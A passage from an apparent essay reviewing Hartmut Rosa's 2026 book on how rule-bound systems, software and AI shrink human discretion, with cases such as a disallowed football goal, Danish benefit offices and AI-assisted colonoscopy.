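But the researchers set only a daily minimum for how long people talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one for a month leaves people lonelier than they would have been anyway.

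There is evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness over shorter periods. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. The relief depended especially on whether people felt heard. The sociologist Janosch Schobin says in a 2026 interview with the Walsroder Zeitung that he uses AI a lot and has discussed philosophy with it, but the interview's headline is *Mit KI hat man eine ziemlich einseitige Freundschaft* ("With AI, you have a rather one-sided friendship").

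Both findings could be true, since something that comforts a person for an evening may still lead her to stay home more over a month. Neither study measured resonance, which is not the same as feeling less lonely. The pianist may experience resonance while playing alone, and someone may feel less lonely after talking to a flattering chatbot that only echoes her.

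## Algorithms, AI and the loss of human judgement

Besides conversing with people, software determines what they may do and does some of their work. Rosa discusses both in *Situation und Konstellation*, published in January 2026. Suhrkamp's English notice, *Situation and Constellation*, translates the subtitle as "On the Disappearance of Human Agency". The German subtitle is more modest and uses the word *Spielraum*, the leeway an employee has when she may make an exception.

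### From acting to executing

Rosa takes the two terms in his title from the German philosopher Hermann Schmitz, who published *Situationen und Konstellationen* in 2005. A situation is a complex whole without sharp limits, and the people in it help to shape it. A constellation consists of clearly identified items in fixed, measurable and often yes-or-no relations, like the points that make up a star sign. Its goals and permitted means usually come from outside. Rosa warns readers not to confuse this sense of "constellation" with that of Adorno and Walter Benjamin, who used the word for a new meaning that suddenly appears when separate ideas or memories come together.

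Rosa first argues that institutions increasingly turn situations into constellations of single items, because these are easier to process and justify. His example is the marking of term papers. More and more guidelines recommend that lecturers use a weighted list of criteria, answering yes, no or partly to whether the question is clear, the structure plausible and the citations correct. Rosa says he has given the top mark to papers that met few or none of these criteria, because the student was enthusiastic and on the track of something new. He has also given a middling mark to papers that met them all but showed no real interest in the subject.

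Next, people stop acting and start executing. Acting means interpreting an ambiguous case with judgement gained from experience, while executing means applying a rule or carrying out a decision made elsewhere. Until a few years ago, a student could come to Rosa's office and ask for three more weeks. He might agree, or he might think her reasons were lazy excuses. Now lecturers have to enter grades in an electronic system by a deadline. After that, a student who needs more time must apply to the examinations office, which hardly knows her and needs a list of criteria to decide.

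Rosa then concedes that machines execute better than people. He has no doubt that an AI can grade by a list of criteria better and faster than he can. He makes the same point about a cashier at a ski lift, where he and his godchild arrived with passes for the wrong day. She wanted to help but could not change the date, cancel the passes or sell him new ones at the online price. He thinks a machine could have done her job at least as well and for less money.

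AI therefore comes late in Rosa's account, after an institution has already reduced the work to something a machine can do. He argues that once people only execute, their discretion shrinks and their judgement withers. He is more cautious about a third effect, writing only that they "could" lose the energy to act. The loss of discretion follows almost by definition, but the other two effects are empirical claims.

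### Petersen's goal

Rosa's best-known case is a football match between Freiburg and Wolfsburg in May 2023. Nils Petersen, a striker the Freiburg fans adored, came on in the 70th minute of his last home game and scored within five minutes. He headed in a second goal shortly before the end. Then the video assistant referee, a team of officials watching video in Cologne, found that a Freiburg player had touched an opponent in midfield well before the goal. They judged it a foul, and the referee disallowed the goal. Nobody on the pitch had protested, and Wolfsburg had nothing left to play for.

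Rosa thinks a referee without video would have taken into account the score, the point in the season, the crowd and Petersen's whole career, perhaps without noticing. The officials in Cologne needed to know only whether there had been contact. Rosa also thinks this difference explains why so many fans hate the system. They whistle and cheer to influence the referee, which makes them part of the game as long as he decides, but they cannot influence the officials in Cologne.

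The case is less clear-cut than Rosa makes it. In the *Corriere* interview he told Gergolet that the goal was disallowed for an offside of millimetres, whereas the book describes a foul. A computer can measure an offside, but someone has to judge whether a slight touch was a foul. So the officials in Cologne also used judgement, although they worked from slow-motion pictures and far from the crowd.

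AI did not decide the matter either. The rule that a foul cancels a goal is much older than video, and the cameras added evidence that the referee could no longer overlook. AI can take over more of the measuring. At the 2022 World Cup, software tracked the players' limbs and alerted the video officials to possible offsides. This makes yes-or-no decisions faster and more exact, but it does not settle what should count as a foul.

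Much of this analysis comes from Rosa's 2024 article with Nell and Lindner on referees. *The referee's fear of the 'VAR'*, Nell's abstract for a June 2024 conference, describes a study comparing two idealised figures. The referee on the field is a "hermeneutic conductor", who interprets a match as it unfolds and has blind spots. The video referee is a "parametric accountant", who checks compliance with the rules. The study finds that the accountant undermines the conductor's authority and produces "structured irresponsibility", in which it becomes unclear who answers for a decision.

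Nell also argues that fans used to hate a particular referee for a specific mistake, but now feel angry at any referee, whom they see as part of a network. This anger can even unite rival groups of fans. The claim is interesting because one might expect video to protect referees. But a comparison of ideal types cannot show how often any of this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare fans' behaviour before and after the Bundesliga introduced video referees in 2017.

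Sports economists have often found that referees unconsciously favour certain teams. *Auswirkungen des Videoschiedsrichters auf Spiele der Fußball-Bundesliga* (2024) examines seasons up to 2022/23 and concludes that video corrects this bias only to a limited extent. Rosa's referee, who takes in the whole situation, may also be influenced by a preference for one team, but the technology that restricts him has not made the game impartial.

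### The Danish benefit offices

The other case comes from a conference in Aarhus in 2024. Many Danish public services are available only online, and applicants often have to enter an address or the number of an identity card or bank card. Homeless people may have none of these. Social scientists had studied picture and sound recordings from service centres, where staff often had to turn away homeless people who had a right to assistance. The researchers were more surprised that the staff were unfriendly and even aggressive towards the people they were there to help.

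Rosa was not surprised. He thinks the employees felt helpless themselves, because they could neither enter the missing number nor obtain it, and that they took out their frustration on the applicants. This is plausible, but he infers their feelings from their behaviour. Overwork or contempt for homeless people could produce the same tone, and one would have to interview the staff to find out which explanation is right.

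The obstacle here is a compulsory field, which a paper form can also have. But a clerk with a paper form can leave the line empty, write a note in the margin and ask a colleague to accept it. She cannot do this if the software requires a number before she can continue. Digital systems can therefore enforce a rule more strictly than paper, even without AI.

Rosa remarks that, as things stand, an AI could probably do the employees' job more efficiently, and they would no longer have to look people in the eye while refusing them. That would end their distress without helping the applicants. It would also remove the one person in the process who could see that a refusal was wrong and complain about it. But an AI could also search other registers for the missing number if the authority allowed it. With either an employee or an AI at the counter, whether a homeless person gets help without a number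 depends on what the authority permits.

### What constellations are good for

Rosa says there are "overwhelmingly good reasons" to rely on fixed criteria in public life, and he devotes a chapter to transparency, efficiency and justice. Students whose lecturer grades from a list of criteria can see why they got their grade and what to improve, and they may be able to challenge the grade. A lecturer with discretion can be arbitrary, vain or corrupt. Rosa told Gergolet that bureaucratic rules are an emancipatory achievement of modernity because, as the sociologist Max Weber wrote a century ago, they prevent arbitrary treatment.

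His examples make discretion look kinder than it is. The book opens with an eleven-year-old girl who drops the burger she has saved up for, and an employee who would like to give her another but isn't allowed to. Most readers will side with the employee, as they will with Petersen and the homeless applicants. But an employee who is allowed to give away burgers could give them only to children he likes the look of. An applicant who knows the criteria can insist on her rights instead of having to make a good impression on a clerk.

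*Book Review* (2026), published in the *European Journal of Social Theory* on 12 June, presses this objection. The reviewer complains that Rosa treats the right action as obvious, and that it always matches what he would do himself. The reviewer asks whether the referee should also have considered if it was the Wolfsburg goalkeeper's birthday, and why the situation should favour Freiburg, which seems to be Rosa's own team. The reviewer adds that one might even tell the girl to take better care of her food, since people waste so much of it.

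Rosa draws on Aristotle's idea of equity, which means correcting a general law where it fits a particular case badly. This explains why an exception can be just, but not who may make one or what happens when two sensible people disagree. The example of the student who needs more time partly answers these questions. She has to give her reasons, and Rosa says the lecturer should explain his decision too. If he also had to do so in writing, and she could appeal, the university could keep some discretion and still protect students from his moods.

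### Do language models fit the picture?

Rosa describes machines mostly as yes-or-no devices. According to the reviewer, he discusses doctors who use AI to work through questions such as whether the patient can stand. But language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not need tick boxes. A language model can read a student's rambling request for more time, notice that she has changed her topic for a good reason, and recommend two weeks instead of three. It can also comment on a term paper that meets none of the formal criteria and identify its original idea.

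A defender of Rosa could answer that a language model still works by calculation and that its developers set its aims from outside. Both points are true, but they do not justify the yes-or-no picture, because a language model can often take account of the student's particular circumstances, which is what matters to her.

His own example of the obituary does not fit the picture either, since nobody writes an obituary by ticking boxes. He told Gergolet that AI leaves people powerless over the result and puts them before or after an activity rather than inside it. He compared this to reaching for a phone at a friend's wedding and feeling oneself step out of the occasion. Someone who asks AI for an obituary gives instructions beforehand and reads the text afterwards. She misses the hour of writing, when she might have remembered something about the dead man or found that she was still angry with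 him.

So the distinction between acting and executing holds up better than the one between situation and constellation. If a manager signs whatever a language model recommends, she is carrying out a decision made elsewhere, however subtle the recommendation. The discretion has moved to a system that cannot answer for its decision as a person can. She may also lose the consistency and transparency that made fixed rules attractive, because a language model can respond differently to two requests that differ only in wording, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. An applicant could then face a decision that follows no clear rule and for which no person takes responsibility.

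But people do not have to use a language model this way. A daughter can write the obituary herself and ask the model to criticize her draft. Rosa's unqualified claim that AI replaces action fits people who hand over the whole task, but not those who use it for advice.

### Does judgement wither?

Rosa told Gergolet that people develop moral judgement by acting, and only if they see each other as morally responsible. If so, people who rarely make decisions would probably get worse at making them. In his view, a teacher who gives a bad mark has to take responsibility for it, and if she cannot, it would be better to leave marking to machines.

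Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel, comparing 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each period lasted only three months, and the doctors were experienced.

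This is what we would expect if Rosa is right, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Time pressure, Rosa's older explanation for much of what goes wrong at work, would fit the result about as well as his new one. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a skill of attention, so the result may not show much about whether a teacher who uses AI gets worse at deciding what a struggling pupil needs.

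By contrast, the philosopher Markus Gabriel explains in Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* why he thinks AI can improve people's moral judgement. Both views could be right about different uses. A teacher who decides on a mark and then asks an AI what she has overlooked still practises deciding and may learn something, but she gets no such practice if she accepts the AI's mark because she has ninety papers to get through.

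### Exhaustion and populism

Rosa connects lost discretion with exhaustion by drawing on the sociologist Eva Illouz, who holds that emotions supply the energy for action. He told Gergolet that if he comes home and finds his parents ill, his feelings make him want to help. Someone who has to suppress or even fight such feelings all day loses that energy, which Rosa says is exactly what burnout is. He is still working on the idea, and Universität Erfurt's *Neue Publikation* announces another book by him, on resonance and "social energy".

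Older research on work supports part of this. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Robert Karasek (1979) analysed surveys of American and Swedish workers and found the most strain among those who faced heavy demands and had little say over how to meet them. A lack of discretion therefore seems to matter in combination with a heavy workload. Karasek's data predate office computers, which suggests that such jobs do not depend on digital technology.

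In the same interview Rosa extended the argument to politics, saying that feelings that count for nothing at work build up and find a political outlet. He thinks politicians feel powerless too, since they went into politics to shape the world and found themselves limited by economic constraints, laws and interest groups. In his view, Trump and Elon Musk attract voters because they promise to ignore these limits, and Brexit campaigners made a similar promise with the slogan "Take back control". Rosa does not see Trump as a model. He said Trump smashes the situation instead of using the room for action within it. He also agreed with Gergolet that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, want a world without ambiguity, and said they want to make the world controllable.

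All this is speculation about motives, and in the book Rosa says only that a longing to act "may" lie unconsciously behind such slogans. The reviewer sees a danger in the theory itself. A politician could announce that foreign rules stifle the nation's life and that he will suspend them and use his own judgement, and the reviewer finds nothing in Rosa's concepts to rule this out. Drawing on Rosa's remark about Trump, one could reply that a leader who ignores the courts takes away other people's room to act. But this reply needs a principle for deciding whose discretion should give way, and the contrast between situations and constellations does not provide one.

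### Jeitinho and jugaad

Rosa names his last chapter after *jeitinho* and *jugaad*. *Jeitinho* is a Brazilian word for finding a way round a rule or an obstacle, often through charm or a personal favour. *Jugaad* is a Hindi word for a solution improvised with whatever is at hand. Rosa wants people at every level of society to regain room for judgement, and to grant it to each other, without giving up the modern project. Gergolet calls the ending a small invitation to disobedience.

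He also says people already do this all the time. In a passage the reviewer quotes, employees hand over the second burger or issue a permit without the tax number, although the rules forbid it. Rosa writes that social life would come to a standstill without such exceptions. The reviewer asks whether there is any real problem, then. There may still be one, because bending a rule requires a person to apply it and a system that allows the exception. The cashier at the ski lift, for example, was willing to help, but the software prevented her from doing so.

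Both arts have drawbacks. A *jeitinho* comes more easily to people with friends in the right office, and the rules that Rosa praises for preventing corruption exist partly to stop such favours. Making the exception official would be safer. A benefit office could let staff override the missing number if they record their reasons, and could later check whether they do so more often for some groups than for others. This applies Rosa's argument to software, but the suggestion is not his. He does not propose rules for AI or discuss catastrophic risks from it in either of his 2026 interviews, with Gergolet and with Cosenza and Gifuni. The "monsters of uncontrollability" he names in the latter are financial markets and war.
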